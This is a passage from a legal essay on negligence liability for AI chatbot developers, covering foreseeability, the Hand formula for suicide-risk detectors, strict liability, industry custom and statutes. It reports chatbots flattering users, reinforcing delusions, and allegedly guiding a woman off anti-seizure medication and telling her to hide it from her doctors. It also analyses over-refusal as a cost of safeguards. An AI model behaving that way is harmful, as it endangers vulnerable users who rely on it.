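Jurors know how things turned out and find it hard to ignore. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured this effect with 76 Stanford undergraduates, who watched slides and listened to about half an hour of recorded testimony about a drawbridge. The city could prevent a flood by hiring someone to operate the bridge in winter, which would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the instructions told students to favour hiring the operator only if they put the yearly chance of a flood above 10%.

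One group acted as officials who had to decide in advance, and 24% of them (6 of 25) chose to hire the operator. The other 51 people heard essentially the same evidence presented as a trial, set after the city had decided against hiring an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of these 51, 57% (29) held the city liable. The judge had warned about half of the 51 about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference.

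The gap might be smaller in a real trial. The students didn't deliberate as jurors do, and nobody told them that the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Professional judges seem to have the same problem, though. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case, with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence, but they didn't rate harm in general as more foreseeable. The researchers suspected that the two groups had understood the question about harm in general differently. If the finding holds, it is a reason to ask jurors about the type of harm before they think about Nora's particular injury.

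The psychological evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study that started this research. One attempt, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed.

Outcomes can also be legitimate evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that courts should consider more systematically whether an outcome helps show how large the risk was beforehand. If a bridge causes a flood in its first winter, an estimate of one flood in a hundred years looks less plausible. A dozen chatbot transcripts with the same pattern are considerably stronger evidence of the chatbot's overall risk than one suicide among hundreds of millions of users, which reveals very little.

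### What the developer knew and what it should have known

A company can't defend itself by showing that nobody there thought of the danger. As Zipursky notes, the test under the Restatement is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and its comments add that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is. So a company that skips a test because a bad result would look awkward in court can't plead ignorance of the result if a reasonable developer would have run the test.

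Choi would expect every developer to know what a reasonably prudent one knows, but not to use research that isn't yet established in practice. That limit makes more sense for techniques than for warnings, because a new training method may not work, while a large developer can easily read a paper about a new danger.

A defendant's actual knowledge still influences jurors. In *Jurors use mental state information to assess breach in negligence cases*, mock jurors gave higher ratings for foreseeability and negligence when they learned that the defendant had considered the risk high. Their negligence ratings fell when they learned that the defendant had considered the risk low, although an unreasonable belief that something is safe is no defence.

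A plaintiff can try to show that the developer was on notice with several kinds of evidence:

- Published research can show that a whole class of models has a fault, but it is weaker evidence of how often that fault injures anyone.
- The developer's own tests are harder to dismiss because they concern its own model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes mental health tests that the company built around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. It could hardly have written such tests without knowing about the failures, although a high failure rate on deliberately hard cases doesn't mean a high rate in ordinary use.
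- Staff warnings are evidence of actual knowledge, especially if they reached the people who decided on release. Garcia relied on the concerns of Google employees in this way.
- User complaints show how failures look in real conversations. But a company with hundreds of millions of users gets complaints about everything, and it may be hard to pick out the serious ones.
- Press reports put the whole industry on notice, even when they concern a competitor's product. Reporters often have little more than a family's account and part of a transcript.
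- Earlier lawsuits contain allegations rather than findings. A developer that still holds the transcripts can check many of those allegations itself.
- Usage data can show how many people are at risk, and often only the developer has it.

### Delusions and suicide, 2022 to 2025

Over about three years, developers gradually received notice that chatbots could reinforce delusions or suicidal thinking. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat back a user's own opinions. From then on, a reasonable developer could have foreseen that its model would agree with people who were wrong, though it would have taken some imagination to foresee that this could lead to a death.

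In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on a companion app called Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. After that report, a developer could no longer call this kind of harm fanciful, though one family's account of one app couldn't show how common it was. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, published the same month, listed encouragement of self-harm among the model's risks.

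The risk of delusions was more speculative at first. In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a journal editorial that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis, but he gave only hypothetical examples. That October, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and traced it partly to people's preference for answers that agree with them. Developers then had a plausible mechanism for the harm and a good reason to test for sycophancy, though probably not yet a reason to hold back a model.

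Sewell Setzer, a child who used a role-play app, died in February 2024, and his mother sued that October. By the end of that year, a general-purpose model developer whose users also confided in its chatbot should at least have been checking how its model behaved in long conversations with people in distress. Setzer's age and the type of app he used are weak grounds for such a company to call similar harm unforeseeable.

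In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. By June, *Rolling Stone* and *The New York Times* had described people whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. After that, a reasonable developer could hardly have treated the risk as speculative. Soelberg killed his mother in August, and the Raine family sued OpenAI the same month. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes further suits in November and December.

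Between those suits, on 27 October, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users were at risk. The last column below applies those estimates to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

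| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These numbers are rough because the categories overlap and the signs are so rare that small changes in method can alter the results considerably. They also measure how many people showed signs of distress, not how many ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI points out that any service with so many users will include some in distress.

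The company's test results are stronger evidence of foreseeability, because anyone who had seen them knew which kinds of conversation the August version of GPT-5 handled badly. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, that version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 27% of those about other mental health problems, such as psychosis. The October version scored 91% and 92%.

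OpenAI also described its suicide and self-harm measures as "longstanding", so it can hardly argue that it hadn't foreseen the danger of suicide. It said it was now adding other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests before release. On delusions, plaintiffs will ask why the standard tests came months after the press reports. OpenAI could answer that it had to define the problem with clinicians before it could measure it, and that the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about which responses were acceptable. That seems a fair explanation for a delay in building a good test, but a weaker one for having no standard test at all.

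### Dangerous medical advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung), which nearly killed him. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's response that its chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

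Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI in October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), they say in the complaint that she went from 400 milligrams a day to zero, and no court has yet tested the claim that the reduction contributed to her death. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that they also allege the chatbot advised her to hide the change from her doctors.

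A developer could have foreseen this type of harm well before either case. Och counts hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and overreliance among the widely recognised risks of AI. Ayanian cites a charity's eating-disorder chatbot that gave an anorexic user tips on losing weight. OpenAI had also worked with physicians on HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions, so it knew that people asked models such questions. Its statement that ChatGPT doesn't replace professionals may help it on other issues, but not much on foreseeability, because a company has little reason to tell people that a chatbot isn't a doctor unless it expects some of them to treat it as one.

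The two cases probably differ in how clearly the conversation signalled danger. Most people who describe symptoms to a chatbot have nothing serious, so a developer would need to estimate how often reassurance is dangerous. A request for help stopping an anti-seizure drug is a much clearer signal, because stopping one without supervision can cause fatal seizures. That harm can be foreseeable even if OpenAI never imagined that its model would tell a patient to deceive her doctors. If Wan's parents can prove what they allege, foreseeability should be one of the easier parts of their case.

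### When hundreds of millions of people use the model

Developers can fairly object that with so many users, every harm is foreseeable. Someone will eventually choke on a meal cooked from a chatbot's recipe, or repeat its advice in an argument that turns violent. If a harm counted as foreseeable just because it will eventually happen to someone, the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing, and developers would be close to insuring their users against bad luck.

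However, foreseeability is a matter of degree when a jury decides breach. Cardi, citing a leading treatise, notes that nearly everything people do carries some remote possibility of harm, and that the law requires precautions when the risk is "appreciable" and the possible consequences are serious. It helps to ask how likely the harm is in a particular kind of conversation, instead of whether it will ever happen to anyone. The chance that someone will choke on food made from any one recipe is tiny, and no higher than with a cookbook. The chance of serious harm is much higher when a chatbot agrees with a suicidal user that she is a burden to her family. Severity also matters, so a developer can reasonably leave most bad restaurant tips alone, even though they are far more common than bad advice about epilepsy drugs.

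How specific the notice was also matters. Carmakers know that many people will die in their cars next year, and that alone doesn't make them negligent. That changes if crash tests show that a fuel tank bursts in rear-end collisions, because the engineers then know what to fix. Similarly, a developer can't conclude that its model is doing anything wrong just from knowing that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If it also knows that the model mishandles about a quarter of the hardest conversations about suicide, it has a specific problem to work on.

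A very large user base also makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about a harm. A small company might go for years without seeing a case like Nora's. Judging by OpenAI's figures, it has enough such conversations every week to measure how its model responds and whether a change helps. By her sixth week, Nora had told the chatbot that she had thought about ending her life, so the company's records contained a specific warning about her. If no employee read it, the company can truthfully say that nobody there knew, but whether somebody should have known depends on how much monitoring was reasonable.

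## How much precaution is reasonable

If Nora's company had paid people to read every conversation, one of them would probably have noticed her. But the company would have needed an enormous staff, and strangers would have read the private messages of millions of people who were in no danger. Reasonable care requires less than that. The best-known attempt to define the limit comes from a court case about a barge.

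### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York Harbor with five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines carelessly, and all six barges broke loose. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, because her attendant, or "bargee", had gone ashore the evening before.

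Her owner wanted compensation, so the federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

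B < P × L

The expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of a $50,000 loss is an expected loss of $500, so leaving out a $300 precaution that removed the risk would be careless, but leaving out a $700 one would be reasonable.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the risk rises in a storm or a crowded harbor, and that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbor, and he made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, since harbor custom might settle that.

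Many courts have since adopted the formula or something close to it. Jurors rarely hear it, though. Perry (2023) notes in *Harmful Precautions* that it is absent from jury instructions, which may limit its practical importance. Its main use is in arguments among lawyers, experts and judges about what a careful company would have done.

### One more precaution

Hand's original formula can require too much when precautions come in degrees. In one of Perry's examples, the expected loss is $200 if the defendant does nothing. Spending $20 cuts it to $50, and spending $100 removes it. Since $100 is less than $200, the original formula seems to require the more expensive precaution. But a defendant who has already spent $20 would be paying another $80 to prevent another $50 of harm. The marginal form avoids this mistake by comparing the extra cost of each further precaution with the extra harm it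 prevents.

The extra harm a precaution prevents also depends on the precautions other people have already taken. Feldman and Kim imagine an expected loss of $100 that the injurer could remove for $60 (*The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, 2005). If the victim has already halved the risk, the same $60 prevents only $50 of harm, and the injurer can reasonably decline to spend it. A developer could make this argument about a wellness app that already has its own good suicide-risk classifier.

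According to the drafters' notes to the third Restatement, which Perry quotes, courts typically let the plaintiff name a precaution and then compare what the defendant did with what would have happened if the defendant had taken it. Courts don't usually calculate marginal values, but the result is often much the same because the comparison starts from the defendant's actual conduct. The comparison goes wrong mainly when the defendant did very little and the plaintiff names a precaution more elaborate than the risk justified.

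In product liability, a reasonable alternative design is an untaken precaution of this kind. For example, Maria Calles argued that Scripto should have childproofed its lighters. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that, by her figures, childproofing would have cost $50 million in total, or a matter of cents per lighter, and would have prevented $200–270 million in fire damage. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a jury could find Scripto negligent, and the parties settled. Nora's lawyers would need an equally specific proposal, such as a particular classifier or a change in post-training, and evidence of its other effects on the product.

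### What counts as a cost

For a language model, the harm side of the comparison includes the deaths and injuries that the precaution would prevent. It also includes dependence on the chatbot, although courts will give this less weight unless it leads to an injury that the law compensates.

The burden of precaution includes building a classifier, running it on every message and paying people to review what it flags. It also includes delay, which falls partly on users. If a new model handles distress better than the old one, every week of further testing leaves people talking to the old one.

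Users bear the larger costs of many safeguards. Perry argues that the conventional Hand formula ignores these costs because it counts only the burden on the defendant. In Perry's example, slowing down would cost a bus driver $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm, but it would also delay passengers who are doctors on their way to a hospital, which would cost patients $480. The formula requires the driver to slow down, even though the total cost ($530) is greater than the benefit.

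A few judges have recognized that a precaution can put other people at risk. In a New Hampshire case decided before *Carroll Towing*, a power cable fell on a telephone line and the noise injured a woman using her phone. She argued that the power company should have put wire baskets where the lines crossed. The court found that the baskets might have left live cables hanging over the street, and held that the company wasn't negligent. In 1999 Judge Richard Posner wrote that a precaution's tendency to cause a different accident is "properly regarded as a cost of the precaution". Perry found very few other decisions that count costs to people other than the defendant, and little explanation in those that do.

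The easiest safeguard for a chatbot is to refuse. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, which a developer can make its model more or less willing to answer. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it may train the model to "clam up" far more often than is desirable, which would also keep the information from people trying to avoid an overdose.

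Refusals can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. If a chatbot ends the conversation whenever Nora mentions despair, she may stop mentioning it or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Repeated warnings can also backfire, though less severely. In a Connecticut case about a pupil who caught encephalitis from a tick on a school trip, one judge worried that too many warnings would distract students from the more serious risks. Users might likewise start skipping a chatbot's crisis line recommendation if it appears after every sad remark.

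Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Most users would probably mind an automated scan less than a stranger reading their messages, and a police visit would be much worse than either. People outside the conversation also gain and lose. A useful answer about medication may help a user's elderly father, and a family may lose a daughter if a warning is missed.

### Two invented detectors

In this example, a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 15,000, are at risk. That percentage matches OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning, but the other numbers are invented. The company uses detector A, and Nora's expert says it should have used detector B, which is more sensitive but raises more false alarms.

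| | Detector A | Detector B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At-risk users caught each week | 12,000 (80%) | 13,500 (90%) | 1,500 |
| Other users flagged each week | 49,925 (0.5%) | 199,700 (2%) | 149,775 |

Detector B finds 1,500 more people at risk each week but raises about 100 extra false alarms for each one. If one catch in 1,000 averts a loss worth $10 million, each catch is worth $10,000 on average, and the extra catches are worth $15 million a week. That is about $100 for each of the 149,775 extra false alarms. So, leaving aside any difference in running costs, detector B is worth using only if a false alarm costs less than about $100.

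Whether a detector is worth adopting can depend on what the company already has. If a false alarm costs $300, detector B has a net benefit of about $75 million a week compared with no detector, but detector A has a net benefit of about $105 million. A company would therefore be careless to have no detector, but one that already had detector A could reasonably decline to replace it with B.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one catch in 1,000 averts a loss. If the true figure is one in 10,000, detector B is worth using only if a false alarm costs less than about $10. The lower figure may well be closer to the truth. If each loss is a death, the original assumption means that detector A prevents twelve deaths a week, or more than 600 a year. At the US suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 people, about 1,400 of the 10 million users would die by suicide in a year, so the detector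 would have to prevent nearly half of those deaths.

The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what the company does next. A short message with a crisis number wastes a few seconds, and detector B could easily be worth using to trigger such messages even at the $10 threshold. Suspending the account of someone who was writing a sad short story could cost well over $100. The company might therefore use the sensitive detector to trigger a gentle message and the stricter one to send a conversation to a human reviewer. It would then need to estimate separately how much good each response does, since a message that costs almost nothing may also help fewer people.

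### Objections to the formula

The example depends on how many deaths an additional catch prevents, which nobody knows. A developer can estimate how many at-risk users a detector misses by testing it on labelled conversations, but those tests don't measure deaths prevented. The same difficulty arises outside AI. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, observes that even Posner and Frank Easterbrook, the two federal judges most in favour of the formula, had never managed to use it to resolve the question of negligence.

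That is a good reason not to expect a precise answer from a jury, but the comparison is still useful because a developer can work out how effective a safeguard would have to be to justify its cost. If almost any plausible figure would justify it, as with childproof lighters, the unknown probability hardly matters. It matters a lot in closer cases such as detector B, where two careful companies could reach different conclusions.

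However, a company that falls slightly short of reasonable care may have to pay for the whole injury, while one that just meets the standard pays nothing. Weil (2023) argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that even small errors by courts, equally likely in either direction, can substantially distort how much care people take. A developer unsure where a jury will set the standard might choose detector B to be safe, especially if the false alarms mostly burden its users.

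Another objection is that nobody can put a price on Nora's life. Cooter (2003) accepts that money can't compensate parents for the death of a child, and proposes deriving a value from what reasonable people spend to reduce such risks. If a reasonable person would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the implied figure is $10 million. This figure measures how people treat small risks, not what a life is worth to the person living it. It also depends on income, because poorer people can afford to spend less on safety. A developer that used local figures would therefore protect poorer users less.

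Even with agreed prices, comparing total costs and benefits can hide who bears the risk. Ford argued that an $11 safety feature for its Pinto would have cost $137 million in total and prevented only $49.5 million of harm, and a jury found it negligent anyway. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes comparing individuals before totals, starting with the person the precaution would burden most and the person with the highest expected loss without it. The article uses this method to explain the Pinto verdict. That explanation seems to work only if some people faced much more danger than others, because Ford's figures average only about $4 of expected loss per car.

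The method fits the detectors better because their risk is spread very unevenly across users. Moving from detector A to detector B gives each at-risk user another 10% chance of being caught, worth $1,000 a week on the original assumptions. Each of the other users faces another 1.5% chance of a false alarm, an average cost of $1.50 if a false alarm costs $100. The totals are almost equal, but the individual stakes differ by a factor of more than 600. Someone who cares about that difference would choose detector B even if the totals somewhat favored detector A, unless a few of the false alarms were disastrous for the people involved.

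A more basic objection is that people have a right to reasonable care, and that a company can't excuse carelessness by showing that it benefits others. Lord Reid took roughly this view in *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case in which a cricket ball struck a woman outside her home. He would consider how likely and how serious an injury was, but not how hard it would have been to prevent. If a club couldn't play without creating a substantial risk, he thought, it shouldn't play there. The club still won, because he considered the risk extremely small. Wright argues more generally that courts vary the standard of care with the rights and relationships of the people involved, in ways that weighing total costs and benefits can't explain.

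On Lord Reid's view, a substantial risk to suicidal users would be unacceptable however many other people found the chatbot convenient. But unlike the woman outside the cricket ground, Nora uses the product and benefits from it. Perry points out that what potential victims lose from a precaution counts even on a theory of tort law that considers only the injurer and the injured. The loss to Nora if the chatbot refuses to discuss her separation would therefore matter even on such a theory, whereas the loss to a tourist who can't find out the height of a building would matter only to someone who wants to minimise the total loss to society.

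### Would strict liability encourage better choices?

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for every injury its model caused, however careful it had been. A jury would not need to choose between detectors A and B, because the company would compare them itself, with far better data than any court has. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that this makes strict liability easier for courts to apply than negligence. Strict liability would also reward a developer for inventing new safeguards, while negligence requires only established ones.

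Weil also thinks that courts define carelessness too narrowly. *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to limit their questions about AI companies in a similar way, without asking whether it was reasonable to build a model with certain features at all.

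Ramakrishnan disagrees, because deciding to release a dangerous product can itself be negligent. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a court would excuse a developer merely because it had no way to predict or prevent its model's dangerous behaviour.

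Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that it gives a developer a reason to withhold too many answers, because the developer pays for all the harm its answers cause but receives only part of their benefit. Suppose each false alarm from the detectors costs the company $5 in staff time and the flagged user $200 in lost help and privacy. Under strict liability, the company will switch to detector B, because that saves it $15 million a week in damages for about $750,000 in staff time. But its users lose about $30 million. A jury in a negligence case could take that loss into account and find that detector A was reasonable.

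Whether a jury would do so depends on whose burden the court counts, which is Perry's point about the formula. If the court counts only the company's own burden, as courts conventionally have, it will compare $750,000 with $15 million and find the company careless for keeping detector A. Negligence then pushes the company towards the same excessive precaution as strict liability. Ramakrishnan's argument therefore depends on courts being willing to count the burden that safeguards place on users. They should, since the users who lose help are often the same people the safeguard is meant to protect.

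Weil's best reply is that subsidies, such as grants, tax credits or prizes, are the right way to reward benefits to third parties. Letting a developer avoid compensating the people it harms is also a subsidy, but a badly targeted one, because it rewards risky products along with useful ones. Weil adds in *The limits of liability* (2024) that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI anyway.

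Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change what the model does in a particular conversation. A developer with a large grant would still save money by refusing the question about medicine doses. To correct that, the government would have to pay for particular kinds of answer in particular circumstances, which no legislature is likely to attempt. This seems right about refusals, though a general subsidy could affect whether a developer offers a chatbot at all. It also doesn't help much that customers capture the benefits, because when a chatbot turns someone away, the developer loses money only if that person pays less or leaves.

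Strict liability could also discourage safeguards by treating their failures as malfunctions. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, notes that the third Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. A company that installs detector A intends it to catch people at risk, so each of its 3,000 weekly misses could count as a malfunction if harm follows. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures, because a company with no detector would avoid this liability.

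The threat of bankruptcy also affects a developer's incentive to take precautions. Ramakrishnan points out that under strict liability, a company facing more liability than it can pay gains little from making the harm somewhat smaller. Under negligence, it still has a reason to take better precautions, because they might free it from liability altogether. Weil would address the problem with punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. If a model caused a harm that its developer could afford to pay for, but that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for having risked the catastrophe.

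The disagreement is narrower for harm to users than for harm to strangers. In the 2023 article, Weil would keep negligence for harm to people who deal with the defendant voluntarily, and in the 2025 article Weil says that users can put some pressure on a company by leaving. Some proposals for strict liability are meant to protect other victims. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is aimed at disasters such as an attack with a bioweapon that AI helped to develop. Market pressure, however, discourages only the faults that users notice and dislike. Nora kept returning to her chatbot because it agreed with her, so market pressure would have encouraged the behaviour that put her in danger.

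## Industry practice, statutes and company promises as measures of care

Jurors deciding whether the company in Nora's case took reasonable care will probably start with what lawyers tell them about what other developers do, what legislators have required and what the company itself promised, rather than by calculating risks and costs. Och expects courts to assemble a standard for AI from sources like these because no federal statute supplies one. Some of these sources deserve much more weight than others, and several have little to do with the kind of harm Nora suffered.

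### Industry custom

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts of the storm, and other tugs on the route had heard them and taken shelter. Neither the *Montrose* nor the *T.J. Hooper* had a working receiver. Their owner could fairly say that tug companies didn't usually supply receivers, since only one line did, although many masters brought their own.

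In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, held that tugs without dependable radios were unseaworthy, even though carrying them was not common practice. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said it can't be the test of what is reasonable because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A dependable radio cost little, and Hand concluded that the owners who had thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

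Courts now treat industry custom as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A developer that does less than its competitors will have to explain why, and one that does as much has a good but incomplete defence. Choi applies the same rule to AI, so following industry standards wouldn't protect a developer if the entire industry took too little care.

There are reasons to give custom less weight here than in an older trade. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an "industry practice" may be the choice of five or six management teams. Those companies also face the same market pressure that rewards sycophancy, so they could all neglect the problem. Custom is a better guide when the people at risk understand the danger and can take their business elsewhere, but Nora did not understand the danger or go elsewhere.

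On the other hand, a developer in such a small field can't easily claim ignorance of a competitor's safeguard, because the companies read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Choi adds that they use broadly similar methods, which makes agreement on good practice more likely.

It is more reasonable to expect one developer's safeguard of every developer when it is easy to copy. The radio was an easy case because anyone could buy one and it worked equally well on any tug. A message with a crisis line's number is similar, and a developer that left it out of a popular chatbot in 2026 could not defend itself well by pointing out that others had left it out too. A post-training method is harder to copy because its inventor may keep it secret, and a method that works on one model may not work on another.

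Competitors couldn't copy OpenAI's method from the test results it published in October 2025, but they could learn that a large improvement in how models handle conversations about psychosis was feasible within months. If a competitor's model still handled them as poorly as OpenAI's old one a year later, a jury could reasonably ask why. The competitor might reply that OpenAI wrote its own test and graded its own answers, but that would be a poor reason for doing nothing instead of building a better test.

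Methods also change so quickly that developers may replace a technique before it becomes customary. I would be surprised if a court ever found that the industry had a customary way to reduce sycophancy.

Developers seem much more likely to customarily measure whether their remedies work than to all adopt the same remedy, since a developer can choose among several remedies but can hardly justify not knowing whether its own works.

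*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that in October 2026, responding to lawsuits by eight states, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading" protections for younger users that "many other AI products lack". If true, this is useful evidence for OpenAI, because it suggests the company does more than custom requires. People suing OpenAI's competitors can also cite the statement as evidence that such protections are feasible. OpenAI's protections may still be inadequate, even if they are the best in the industry, because the whole industry may take too little care.

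### A professional standard

The *Hooper* rule doesn't apply in most malpractice cases against doctors and lawyers. Jurors decide only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practice, and they can't find the custom itself careless. An expert witness usually has to tell them what the custom is. A practitioner who follows a recognised minority school of thought has taken proper care, even if most colleagues disagree.

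In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks whether courts should judge people who build AI models in this way. Choi would reserve the professional standard for work that society needs even though uncertain science forces practitioners to rely on judgement and makes bad outcomes common. Without some deference, jurors would find it too easy to blame a doctor whenever a patient died.

In 2024 Choi doubted that AI work qualified, because people could still do without it and because an algorithm does so much of the construction that developers have less room for individual judgement than conventional programmers. Choi therefore favoured strict liability for the time being. Once AI became part of ordinary life, courts could apply reasonable care where experts agreed on basic standards and the professional standard where they didn't. In the essay on negligence later that year, Choi was more sympathetic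 to the professional standard, suggesting that it might fit AI better because practices were changing too fast for a single rule.

Experts seem more likely to agree on how to train a model than on what it should say to someone in Nora's state. Even the clinicians who graded OpenAI's test responses often disagreed. That disagreement leaves room for professional judgement, but the relevant profession is crisis counselling or psychiatry, and an engineer has no special claim to deference on what the model should say.

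In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and they would develop technical standards together and police their own members. Sharma wants engineers, who now work for profit-seeking companies, to have a duty to the public that comes before their employers' wishes.

AI developers have no licences or shared training, but Choi argues persuasively that a field doesn't need formal credentials for the malpractice standard to apply. Courts first applied it to medicine and law when both had little prestige and were weak from infighting. AI developers' lack of settled practice is a bigger problem. Without an established custom, an expert witness can report little more than the habits of a few companies, so those companies would in effect set their own standard.

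The professional standard would help Nora in some ways. Choi points out that a professional can't escape malpractice claims through a contract, so the chatbot's terms of service couldn't waive hers. Experts would also have to describe the industry's practices in court, where outsiders could examine them. But many states require a member of the profession to certify that a malpractice claim has merit, and Nora might struggle to find an engineer willing to do so. She would also lose her best argument if every developer had neglected sycophancy. Courts have stopped deferring to architects and engineers in this way, and they have little reason to start with AI developers.

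Choi's essay also discusses a duty of loyalty, which would require a developer to put users' interests before its own. Such a duty has some appeal if a company kept a flattering model because it brought people like Nora back every night. But Choi doubts that engineers could tell from such a duty what to do differently, and a jury could already find the company careless for keeping the model.

### When breaking a statute proves carelessness

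Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant that breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent, and jurors don't need to weigh costs and benefits. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

A plaintiff can rely on a statute only if it was meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and waves washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the purpose of the rule was to stop disease from spreading among animals, so the owner of the sheep couldn't rely on it.

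This limit matters a great deal for AI because most of the new rules for general-purpose models address disasters. The table covers the main rules.

| Instrument | Main concern | What it asks of companies | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm, and harm to minors | Keep a suicide-prevention protocol and refer users to crisis services | Binding; injured users can sue |
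| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Binding; the state enforces it |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Binding from January 2027; the state enforces it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a framework, and pay for annual independent audits | Binding in stages from January 2027; the state enforces it |
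| EU code of practice | Transparency, copyright and large-scale risks | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| NIST risk framework | AI risks of every kind | Identify, measure and manage risks | Voluntary |

### Rules that protect ordinary users

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), is the only one of these instruments written for cases like Nora's. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general-purpose chatbot with memory seems to fit that definition. The statute exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but Nora's chatbot did much more than help with spreadsheets.

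The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. A developer that runs the chatbot itself is the operator, but if a deployer builds a wellness app on the developer's model, the operator is probably the deployer.

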